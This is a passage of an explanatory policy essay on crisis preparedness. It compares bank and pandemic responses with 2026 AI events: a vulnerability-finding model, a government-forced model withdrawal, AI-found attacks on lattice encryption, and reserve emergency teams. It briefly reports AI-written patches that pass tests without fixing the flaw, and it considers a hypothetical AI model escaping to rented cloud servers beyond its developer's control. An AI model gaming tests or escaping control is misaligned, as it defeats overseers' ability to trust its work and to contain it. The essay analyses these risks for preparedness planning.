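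The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits up to a limit, first used its standard method at Silicon Valley Bank, protecting insured deposits and promising customers with uninsured deposits part of their money within a week. When customers of other banks began moving their deposits, the government invoked a legal exception for threats to the whole financial system, which allowed the FDIC to protect every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, used its emergency powers to create a programme that lent to banks for up to a year. It accepted bonds as security at face value, although their market price had fallen.

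These powers suited the crisis because the laws behind them did not specify a bank or a cause. But officials also depended on detailed written procedures. FDIC staff had practised with the agency's playbooks for running a "bridge bank", a temporary bank that keeps a failed one operating until someone buys it. The FDIC also called on foreign regulators it knew from planning for much larger banks. Silicon Valley Bank had not tested in 2022 whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve, and it struggled to do so when it needed to.

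The Bank of England's preferred plan for Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary was an ordinary insolvency, which it announced on a Friday. By Monday morning it had instead sold the subsidiary to HSBC for £1. It had done little planning for this subsidiary, but it had documents covering every method of resolution, so staff who did not know the subsidiary could join the work quickly.

The FDIC estimated that using the broad American powers to protect uninsured deposits at the two banks cost $15.8 billion, which it would recover from the banking industry. The decision may also encourage large depositors to choose banks less carefully, because they now have reason to expect a rescue.

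| What regulators had | What happened to it in March 2023 |
|---|---|
| American powers to lend and to protect all deposits | Officials used them to design new measures in a weekend |
| Bridge-bank playbooks | The FDIC followed them |
| Contacts from planning for global banks | The FDIC reused them for smaller banks |
| Swiss draft law on emergency loans | The government enacted it by decree and applied it to a merger |
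| AT1 bonds | FINMA had them written off, and a court later ruled this unlawful |
| Insolvency plan for the British subsidiary | The Bank of England replaced it with a sale |
| Resolution plan for Credit Suisse | It was ready, but the authorities did not use it |

### Why parts outlast plans

In both Britain and Switzerland, officials dropped the main plan but kept a draft law they had prepared alongside it. Simple arithmetic suggests that this should happen often. Suppose a plan has five parts, each depending on an independent assumption with a 70% chance of being true. All five assumptions will hold only about 17% of the time, but on average three and a half parts will still be usable.

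Planners can reuse parts of a plan in a different crisis only if those parts work separately. In the procedure for an escaped AI model, officials could write the order to a cloud company so that it covers any dangerous program, whether a model copied itself there or criminals installed it. They could also keep the contact list as a separate document. If the model turned out to be on private computers, the order would not help, but officials would still know whom to call.

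The histories also suggest that planners should pay more attention to how a crisis does its damage than to what it is called. The Credit Suisse plan had the right name but addressed the wrong weakness. The MERS research concerned a different disease, but the two viruses' spikes worked in the same way. "Loss of control" is a similarly broad name, covering a variety of scenarios in Mengesha and colleagues' work.

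This advice is easier to follow in hindsight. "Ready for flu, ready for anything" was also a claim about shared mechanisms, since influenza and COVID-19 both spread through the air and fill hospitals. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the Inquiry that influenza had proved an imperfect model. The vaccine researchers had more reason for confidence because they had tried their method on several viruses, while British officials had never held an exercise in which a new disease other than influenza caused a pandemic.

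Saying that parts of a plan outlast the whole can also make the plan look better than it was. Anyone who divides a plan finely enough will find a part that survived, even if it is only a list of telephone numbers. The surviving parts were also not necessarily the important ones. The influenza bill helped Britain keep its hospitals and courts running, but a testing system that could expand quickly might have saved far more lives.

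### Hindsight and famous cases

Hallett judged the preparations knowing which disease had come. If severe influenza had arrived in 2020, the antivirals would have been valuable, and an inquiry might have criticised officials for spending money on quarantine centres. Some of her criticism does not depend on hindsight. Exercise Alice took place four years before the pandemic, and the World Health Organization listed MERS and SARS as priorities for research in 2017 and 2018. But officials receive many warnings, and a fair judgement would also count the ones that came to nothing.

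These cases are famous because the response went unusually badly or well, which makes them a poor sample. When a plan fits its crisis, there is seldom much to investigate. Hallett's report mentions one such success, during the West African Ebola epidemic, when British officials screened travellers at the main airports and traced the contacts of people who fell ill. Britain had three cases, and none infected anyone else. A sample of quiet episodes like this would make specific plans look considerably better.

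The vaccine history has the opposite bias, because people remember the research that found a second use. Laboratories have designed many vaccines for diseases that faded away, and most of that work has not yet helped against anything else. To estimate how often preparation for one crisis helps in another, someone would have to trace what became of every plan and project a government funded in one year, such as 2010.

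## What officials and companies relied on in the AI events of 2026

The case histories so far come from public health and banking, where officials had decades of experience. In 2026, three events involving AI made officials and companies act within days or weeks, though none became a catastrophe. Anthropic built a model that could find and exploit software flaws, the US government forced the company to withdraw two later models, and Anthropic's unreleased models found an attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards.

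### A model that finds software flaws

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. According to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), the company planned to give about 40 technology companies access and had briefed senior US officials beforehand. The companies were to find flaws in important software before other developers had similar models. The launch partners named in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* include Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software.

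On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. The two officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). They needed no emergency power to warn the banks, and neither outlet mentions an order.

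Much of what the officials used already existed. Regulators had classed all these banks as systemically important, meaning that the failure of one could damage the whole financial system. The Federal Reserve's examiners knew how the banks worked, and existing rules required banks to hold some capital against losses from cyberattacks. The officials were also lucky that many bank chiefs were already in Washington for an industry meeting.

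Neither outlet mentions a written plan, and Bloomberg says the officials arranged the meeting at short notice. They may have followed a plan that reporters did not know about, but a list of names would have been enough to arrange the meeting. Canada's central bank held a similar meeting that Friday.

The arrangement depended on Anthropic's consent. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said the company had agreed to hold the model back until officials had "figured everything out", while Anthropic cited its own worries about security. The two sides cooperated even while fighting in court over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Apparently, a company can keep working with some officials during a dispute with others, at least when the company wants to talk.

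Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tracked AI's cyber skills since 2023, using harder tests as models improved. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of expert-level exercises, which involve breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden file or code. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025.

AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model. A team assembled in April could perhaps have run the same test, but it would have had no earlier results to show how large the improvement was.

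AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, because no one was defending the simulated network and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI advised organisations to install updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep good logs. Security staff could have given the same advice before Mythos existed, and it would also help against human hackers.

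### More flaws than anyone could repair

On 2 June Anthropic expanded Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including operators of power, water and health services. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* reports that by then the company considered finding flaws easier than confirming them, telling the right people and getting them fixed.

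The backlog grew over the summer. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), its models had found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months, of which people had been able to review about 6,000. At that pace, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years, even if the models found nothing more.

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, with 217 (about 0.6%) marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings, or thousands each month, but only 15 fixes.

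These figures make the response look worse than it was. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger covers only flaws that Anthropic reports to open-source projects. If Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly repairs a flaw in its own product, the ledger does not change. The true number of repairs could be much higher, but outsiders cannot count them.

The shortage is probably real for open-source projects. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic's new scanning service leaves more of the checking to software maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe real vulnerabilities. Each mistaken report takes time a maintainer could have spent on a repair.

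AI could eventually do the repairs as well, but the first results were poor. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write fixes for six serious flaws in real software. Few fixes blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without also changing how the software behaved. Some passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. Newer models may do better.

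Glasswing greatly expanded one general capacity, finding flaws, but did not expand the capacity to check and repair them as much. If reviewers can confirm 1,000 findings a month, a model that produces 6,000 is useful mainly because they can start with the most dangerous. The officials in RAND's exercises kept asking for fast analysis of AI models, and they could face the same problem if nobody were ready to act on it.

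A detailed plan would have exposed the shortage before April by tracing a single flaw from discovery to installed repair and listing who would do each step and how many they could do in a month. Anthropic may still have been right to start searching, because attackers would soon have similar models. But the plan would have given its partners a reason to pay for more maintainers at the same time.

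### Two models withdrawn in June

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set out a voluntary system for overseeing the most advanced models. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order required national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities, then design a framework through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model was covered. The order stated that it created no mandatory licensing. Just Security, a website on national security law, argued that the government could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without an existing statutory power or a new law.

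Ten days later, on 12 June, before the framework existed, the Commerce Department used its existing export control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The ban probably led to a full withdrawal because an online service can rarely verify each user's nationality.

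Export rules control which goods and technologies reach other countries. They also cover "deemed exports", in which someone gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the deemed-export rule is a strained basis for the June order because a model's future answers do not exist yet. The bureau that runs the export rules has also said that potential access of this kind does not count as releasing technology.

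The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that contained the category for model weights. Thirteen months after discarding that better-suited measure, officials had to rely on a general one.

The department also had technical expertise. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release since 2024, with the companies' agreement, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the June decision was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. It apparently followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way to make a model ignore its safeguards.

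Officials used a legal power that was never designed for this problem, and the order took effect quickly, without waiting for Congress or the new framework. Advocates of general authority hope for this kind of response. But the withdrawal shows only that the company complied, not that the models were too dangerous to sell or that 19 days made them any safer.

The order may also have made "voluntary" cooperation harder for other developers to refuse. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name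 only.

### When officials can use a power for anything

The speed of the June order also worries its critics. Transformer called the decision entirely arbitrary and noted that it disrupted customers already using the model. Because the administration was already in conflict with Anthropic, outsiders could not easily tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The James Madison Institute warns that any regulatory choke point, however well-intentioned, will become a political tool for a later administration.

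This objection applies to every broad emergency power in the published plans, including a standing power to shut down any computer system. A power broad enough to cover crises nobody has described will also cover many situations that are not crises, so officials have more chances to misuse it than they would a narrow power.

Whether a broad emergency power is worth having depends partly on how often officials use it with good reason, which some invented figures can illustrate. Suppose that each justified use prevents 30 units of harm and each unjustified use causes 10. The power is then worth having if more than 25% of its uses are justified. If a strict time limit reduced the harm from an unjustified use to 5 units, and the benefit of a justified use to 27, the threshold would fall to about 16%, so a safeguard can be worthwhile even if it weakens the response a little.

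Time limits work without anyone having to win an argument. If orders had lapsed after 14 days unless a second official renewed them with written reasons, the department would have had to defend the June order once before the models returned. But officials can renew a weak order repeatedly, and a company can lose many of its customers in two weeks.

Courts can examine the reasons, but usually too slowly. Credit Suisse's bondholders waited more than two years for a ruling on a decision made over a weekend, and a lawsuit against the June order would probably have lasted longer than the order itself. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual US rules on judicial review of agencies. Film censorship law offers a better approach. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court held that a censor who wants to stop a film must go to court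 promptly and carry the burden of proof. Congress could put similar duties in a law giving officials power over AI models, whether or not judges come to treat the models as protected speech.

Disclosure would help reduce the suspicion of bias. If the department had published beforehand what level of danger justifies a withdrawal, anyone could have checked whether it treated Anthropic and OpenAI alike. It could have done this without revealing jailbreak details that would help attackers. The August framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't check decisions against it.

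These safeguards set how long an order can last, who reviews it and what officials must explain. They apply to any kind of emergency, so Congress doesn't have to predict the next danger. Their main drawback is delay, which matters a great deal only if the review has to come before the order.

Authority and trusted channels are both part of general capacity, and officials who use their authority carelessly can also lose the trusted channels. If Amazon's report did lead to the ban, other companies may hesitate to tell the government about a weakness in a partner's model, or may be eager to report one in a rival's.

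### An attack on new encryption standards

The third event began with a mathematical result. A large quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued standards meant to resist such attacks. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. These problems seem extremely hard to solve, even for a quantum computer.

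Anthropic had dealt with a smaller version of this event in July, when it used Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in HAWK, a candidate for an additional standard. It posted the result on NIST's public forum the same day. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimated work needed to break the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, though the larger versions remained impractical to attack. HAWK was not yet protecting anyone's data, and cryptographers already used the forum to discuss such results.

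The lattice results concerned finished standards, and Anthropic took more care with them. According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), the company sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published the papers on 30 November. Rumours reached the press two days before publication.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published its assessment on the same day as the papers. The group was public by 29 November, when *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) described it as newly established. Neither Otto nor the group's website gives a founding date. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic shared the results with "several of us" on 16 November, but this doesn't establish whether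 the group existed by then. An engineer at Anthropic announced the group and said it was independent of the company.

CIRG was only days old, but only its name, its website and its members' agreement to speak together were new. Universities and companies had funded the members' expertise over decades, mostly without an AI crisis in mind. The group lists 21 members at universities and companies in America, Europe and Asia, who serve in a personal capacity. Several have spent their careers on lattices, and one, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, helped design both of the standards in question, so he is unusually able to judge an attack on them, though he also has a reason to hope it fails.

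CIRG had no formal authority, so although it could check a proof it was given, it could not have forced a reluctant company to hand one over. Its website did not explain how it would choose incidents or publish findings.

### What the reviewers found

The attack needs a quantum computer, and it matters mainly because it makes security grow more slowly with size than cryptographers had expected for a certain kind of lattice. They had expected the attack time to grow exponentially, such as 2ⁿ, where n is the size of each block in the lattice, but it grows roughly as n^(log n). Ignoring constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹² under exponential growth, but only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹ under the new formula.

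The two standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks, so the improvement does not help much against them. The constants are also enormous. CIRG estimated that breaking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, many more than attacks that were already hopeless would need. It used AI models to improve the attack and estimate how much computation it would need. It expected others to improve the attack soon, but said it was an open question whether those improvements would make it practical.

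It advised continuing the move to the new standards, because the older encryption is much easier for a quantum computer to break. It also recommended combining methods that rest on different mathematics, and building systems that let engineers replace one method quickly. NIST had already chosen a backup called HQC, which does not use lattices. This is close to Wildavsky's advice to use several sources of power.

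On 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards, but that organisations should move to them faster. The government had received the drafts 17 days earlier. Unlike CIRG, NIST could act on its conclusion, because it controls the civilian standards and can change the dates by which organisations must abandon older ones.

### The discoveries nobody would explain

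Other findings caused more alarm that week. On 2 December the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, and two other government offices said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but that these discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. They did not say which encryption was affected.

*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that the warning caused confusion. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how people tried to work out what had happened. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both main kinds of current web encryption were affected. A former NSA official said people were reading too much into the warnings. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance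 that someone might have found a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, a common method, without a quantum computer.

As Soghoian understands it, the experts who knew the details had promised to keep them secret. NIST's statement did not help, because it named no algorithms and seemed to address only the published research. The agencies had good reason not to publish a working attack, but they had no trusted outside body to examine the secret findings and tell the public how serious they were, as CIRG had done for the published findings.

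Officials and companies had a detailed plan for the repair. In June, Executive Order 14412 had directed the government to speed up its move to quantum-resistant encryption, and agencies and companies had been preparing for that change for years. If Valsorda is right, the immediate danger came from AI and ordinary computers, which was not what the planners had in mind. The replacement would still work because the new standards do not use elliptic curves. The plan specified which methods to replace, so it was useful regardless of who or what broke them.

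Its schedule was less adaptable because it depended on organisations having years. Soghoian fears a rushed replacement, without the kind of planning and testing that engineers did before 2000 to correct the dates in old software. Rushing could itself take important systems down.

### Comparing the three responses

| | Mythos Preview | June order | Encryption results |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials used | Persuasion | Export rules | Control of the standards |
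| Already in place | AISI's tests; bank supervision | Export officials; voluntary model testing | Lattice specialists; NIST's forum; a backup standard |
| Written beforehand | No plan that reporters mention for the bank meeting | A framework that agencies still had to design | A plan to replace older encryption |
| Put together for the event | Bank meeting; Glasswing | Legal argument for applying export rules to a model | Probably the review group |
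| What ran short | People to check and repair flaws | Agreed tests and thresholds | Public explanation of the secret findings |

General capacity made the first response possible each time. Officials knew which banks to call, had a law they could apply more broadly than intended, or could rely on people who had studied lattices for decades. Later difficulties came mostly from questions someone could have settled in advance, such as who repairs a flaw, what makes a model too dangerous to sell, and who may see a secret result. The plan to replace old encryption had settled some of these kinds of questions for its own area, and it proved useful against a danger its writers may not have expected.

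Improvising was easier in these events than it would be in a catastrophe. In two of them, Anthropic knew about the danger first and chose when to reveal it. It briefed officials before announcing Mythos Preview and gave reviewers two weeks with the lattice papers. If a model escaped to rented servers, its developer probably couldn't choose the timing, and a developer that feared an order like the one in June might not alert officials at all.

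All three also mainly concerned cybersecurity, the field in which Mengesha and colleagues' raters thought governments could improvise best. The bank meeting and the review group are therefore weak evidence that officials could assemble a response to an escaped model in a few days.

It is also hard to know whether a response worked when nothing terrible happens. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knew of attackers using only two of them. Glasswing's partners may have fixed the dangerous ones in time, or attackers may never have wanted most of them. The bank meeting may likewise have prevented an attack, or it may only have told five executives what their security staff already knew.

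The events also put little strain on the people involved. They came months apart, so the same officials and experts never had to handle two at once, and the telephones and power stayed on. Most importantly, Anthropic obeyed the June order. Export rules can make a company withdraw its model, but they can't control a model that has already left the company's computers.

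## Whether standing emergency teams last until they are needed

Most of the people who responded to the AI events of 2026 were already employed in jobs such as supervising banks or studying lattices. It is harder to keep a team ready for an unspecified crisis. No particular threat justifies the budget, so the team may never form, or it may drift into other work or break up before anything happens. A loose group of researchers and forecasters has been trying to build such a team since 2020, and its members have written openly about what went wrong.

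### From Epidemic Forecasting to ALERT

Epidemic Forecasting was a research group that formed during COVID-19. According to *Case for emergency response teams* (technicalities and Kulveit, 2022), people connected with the group advised legislators and international bodies and published in leading journals. Gavin Leech (who posts as technicalities) and Kulveit say the group was effective only because its core members already knew each other, from a research programme in Oxford or from the Czech branch of effective altruism. They say it was often short of project managers, especially ones who could also do research. They also thought the group would have done much better if its members had trained together before the pandemic and sorted out their differences in management style and commitment.

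Leech and Jan Kulveit proposed the Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team, or ALERT, so that responders would not have to start from nothing next time ("longtermists" give great weight to the distant future). They doubted that the best people would agree to sit idle between emergencies, so they suggested a reserve of 30 to 50 people with other work, each more than 90% likely to be free at two days' notice. A dormant organisation would already be legally set up, with money in its account and managers on call. The reservists would practise together for 7 to 14 days a year. Ten days of practice for 40 reservists would total 400 person-days a year.

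By October 2022 ALERT had seed funding, a board and 50 candidate reservists. The organisers had held 30 interviews and trials for a director and other key staff. When one volunteer wrote that he thought he had signed up but had heard nothing, Leech replied that he was leaving confirmations to the director, who had not yet been hired.

The project faded instead. Leech wrote in June 2024 that ALERT had remained five people and a list of contacts to the end. The main obstacle was that it had to find a chief executive and funding at the same time, and each depended on the other. Joel Becker, who later gave money to ALERT's successor, had a rough and possibly mistaken understanding that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, set a very high bar for the leader of any such project. Good candidates also had reason to hesitate before leaving a job for a team without money.

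ALERT only partly supports the idea that nobody will pay for general capacity. It recruited volunteers easily and found a first donor, but it never had a full-time leader to turn its list of volunteers into a team.

### Sentinel keeps the forecasters

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, revived the idea on Manifund, a crowdfunding site. In his pitch, *ALERT*, he calls the project "a bet on variance", because a reserve team is more useful the more surprising the future is. He raised $10,000 by March 2024 and later founded Sentinel with Rai Sur, a software entrepreneur. Sentinel's forecasters would watch the news for signs of a coming catastrophe, and its reservists would act on their warnings.

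According to *Sentinel Funding Memo* (Sempere and Sur, 2024), Sentinel had four forecasters and a response team of ten in August 2024. The ten included both founders and a biosecurity consultant who was mainly an adviser. Sentinel's *Emergency response team* describes the people it wanted as "capable strays", who could drop everything because they had no conventional job. Such people are easier to call up, but choosing them rules out many of the engineers and officials an AI crisis would require.

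Sentinel's forecasting soon went better than its response work. After the reservists had a trial run during Iran's attacks on Israel, Sempere was much more confident that Sentinel could detect a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in advance than that it could do anything about one. Some sceptics had already advised the founders to do only the forecasting.

Sentinel has since come close to following that advice. In November 2025 its founders, rai and Sempere (2025), reported in *Sentinel* that they had cut back emergency response that year for lack of money. They had about $700,000 of the $1.6 million they wanted, and had put some into leadership, software, forecasters and publicity but none into emergency response. They had also given up on a hand-picked reserve, which they now thought limiting and hard to expand. They hoped to build an alert system that volunteers could sign up for themselves, listing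 their skills.

*Sentinel Global Risks Watch* was still publishing weekly roundups on 20 April 2026 (Sempere, 2026). That week its forecasters put the chance of a cyberattack causing more than $15 billion in damage within a year at 14%. Sentinel's subscribers had grown from 552 to 3,936 in the year to November 2025. Readers can judge these forecasts every week, while a reserve team has nothing comparable to show a donor in a quiet year.

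The founders' favourite precedent, VaccinateCA, also gives reason to doubt that anyone needs a reserve. Its volunteers, mostly from the technology industry, phoned pharmacies during the vaccine rollout to find out which had doses, and within days they had a better list than the authorities. VaccinateCA formed after the shortage began and Epidemic Forecasting after the pandemic began, so both are evidence that capable people can organise themselves during a crisis. In a crisis that lasted only four days, though, volunteers would still be organising when it ended.

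### Who raises the alarm

Even a fully staffed reserve is useless unless someone calls it up in time. This activation problem also came up in the discussion of Tyre's post. In the ALERT proposal, technicalities and Kulveit wanted one person to watch the world and activate the right team at a clearly specified and fairly low level of risk, but elsewhere they wrote that the bar for activation should be high. Both could be right if "low" refers to probability and "high" to severity, but they did not give a figure for either. They expected much of ALERT's value to come from unexpected events, and admitted that people might find such events hard to identify and agree on. A trigger based on the harm done, like China's severity levels, would cover unexpected events, but only after some of the harm had happened.

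Sentinel left it to its forecasters to alert the reservists when they judged the risk high enough. It also gives each weekly roundup a colour code, but when a reader asked what yellow meant, Sentinel admitted that the codes were "a bit undefined".

False alarms take reservists away from their other jobs. Julia Wise, who had recently tried to organise a similar effort on the risk of nuclear war, worried about wasting people's time if it proved unimportant, and about asking for too little of their time if it proved extremely important. An invented example shows why it is hard to avoid both. Suppose that calling up 40 reservists for two weeks uses 80 weeks of work, and that prompt action in a real emergency is worth 1,600 weeks. The organiser should then call them up whenever the chance of a real emergency is above 5%. At that threshold, 19 out of 20 alarms would be false. If one in twenty of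 the remaining reservists quit after each false alarm, only about 15 of the 40 would be left for the twentieth alarm.

The organiser could lose fewer people by calling them up in stages. Three reservists who spend two days checking a report use six working days in total, and most alarms could end there. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, did something similar with its staff. Its co-founder Peter Wildeford says it moved five researchers to full-time COVID-19 work in March 2020, found no promising opportunities that were better than its normal work, and kept only one of them on the pandemic for another six months. The other four could return to their usual projects, so the organisation kept its team despite losing some research time.

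Becker worried about the opposite failure, in which an alarm goes off and nobody responds. He preferred to put monitoring, alarms and response in one organisation, as companies do for computer security, and was involved in a project that planned to do this for biological threats. Sentinel had also combined all three, but it still cut its response work.

### Two government institutes

Governments can fund a team for longer than most donors will. Britain set up a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023 with £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and gave more emphasis to crime and national security and none to bias. The institute kept testing models through these changes and a change of governing party, and it tested Mythos Preview in 2026.

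The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, in November 2023. It began with much less money; Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. The Trump administration kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and directed it towards voluntary standards and national security.

The American centre fared much worse in 2026 than the British institute. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Fall had been in charge at the time of the June order against Anthropic. In October Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio and began leading a new task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House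 AI czar*). By November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls the centre "tiny" and reports that its staff were answering to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence.

Congress may make the centre harder to abolish. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. A House committee approved the bill on 25 June. The law would not by itself supply the money, which Congress provides separately, or keep a director in the job.

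Both institutes have outlasted a change of government, so a general team can evidently survive without one particular threat to justify it. But a general purpose makes a team easy to redirect. Officials in both countries dropped the word "safety" from the name and changed the priorities without closing either institute. A team with one narrow legal duty, such as inspecting nuclear plants, would be harder to redirect.

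### Whether daily work keeps a team ready

Testing models every week gives an institute results that help justify its budget, and its staff learn about new systems as they appear. Reservists who meet once a year would have to catch up during a crisis. The American centre had tested models since 2024 but still lost its director and its freedom to publish, which suggests that daily work protects expertise better than it protects leadership or independence.

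Teams also maintain only the skills they use in their daily work. An institute's testers get better at examining models, which would help them recognise an escaped model, but they do not practise persuading a cloud company to switch off its servers at night. Sentinel's forecasters likewise did not get better at responding to what they forecast.

World Central Kitchen, a food charity that Sempere and Sur admire, avoids this problem because disasters happen often enough to keep it working. In 2017 it cooked in Houston after Hurricane Harvey and about a month later began work in Puerto Rico, where it served nearly 4 million meals. AI response teams can't count on a suitable emergency every year, so they would have to rehearse the parts of the response that testing doesn't cover.

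This comparison is far from controlled, because the teams with daily work were government bodies with far more money than the small charitable projects that waited in reserve. A well-funded reserve, like those that many armies keep, might last much longer than ALERT did. Still, adding emergency duties and a few drills to an existing institute avoids the search for a founder and a donor that stopped ALERT.

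### Plans need upkeep too

Written plans can also go out of date before they are needed. Britain's influenza strategy had not been updated for more than eight years when COVID-19 arrived. An AI plan could go out of date within months as companies overtake each other and change the firms that host their models. A procedure that listed the director of the American centre as a contact would have needed a new name in July 2026, and the centre still had no permanent director by November.

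| Preparation | Upkeep it needs | What happens if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| List of reservists | Regular checks that each person is still available | The names stay on the list after the people have moved on |
| Working team | Salaries, recruitment and a director | Staff leave or take on other duties |
| Emergency fund | Protection from other uses | Someone spends it |
| Contingency plan | Checks of names, legal powers and technical assumptions | The plan looks the same but no longer works |

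A list of reservists, like a written plan, can look complete long after it has gone out of date. People notice sooner when a working team falls apart, because its reports stop coming.

Plans are usually cheaper to maintain than a standing team, though this depends on how quickly the facts change. A head of emergency response would cost $150,000 a year and three drills would cost $45,000, by rai and Sempere's estimate, for a total of $195,000. At the same salary, a week of an official's time costs about $2,900. If two officials each spent a week reviewing a plan twice a year, its upkeep would cost about $11,500 a year, and $195,000 would maintain about 17 plans. With monthly reviews, the upkeep would cost about $69,000, and the same money would maintain fewer than three. These review schedules are invented, but a plan for advanced AI probably needs reviewing more often than a plan for floods.

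A neglected plan is also easier to revive than a team that has broken up. British officials quickly adapted their draft influenza bill, but the familiarity that made Epidemic Forecasting work can't be preserved in a document. However, reviving a plan requires someone who understands the reasoning behind it.

The same people could maintain both general response capacity and scenario-specific plans. The head of emergency response whom rai and Sempere hoped to hire would have spent quiet periods writing playbooks for different scenarios, running drills and negotiating agreements with partners. That would give a general team useful work between crises and each plan an owner who notices when it goes out of date. In November 2025 the post still had no donor.

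## Testing an investment before the crisis comes

A fully staffed team or an up-to-date plan can still be useless in the crisis that arrives. Planners can discover some of these failures beforehand, because investments that look general often depend on conditions nobody has written down. Two established planning methods help find those conditions. A further test would check the planners' judgement against scenarios that other people wrote.

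### Finding the load-bearing assumptions

RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around 1990, when the Soviet Union was collapsing and it no longer seemed safe to plan for the most likely future. The method starts from an existing plan. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe five steps:

1. List the plan's assumptions about the future, including unstated ones. Planners can find these by looking at the choices in the plan and working out what the world would have to be like for each choice to be right.
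2. Pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could make them false during the period the plan covers.
3. Set signposts that would show each of these assumptions starting to fail.
4. Choose *shaping actions*, which usually make an assumption more likely to hold.
5. Choose *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the last two steps with a drive to a restaurant in an unreliable car. Repairing the car is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action. The two can conflict. For example, someone who meets a wild animal should stand their ground, because backing away to get a head start may provoke an attack. Similarly, officials who depend on a company's goodwill could lose it by publicly drafting an order against the company.

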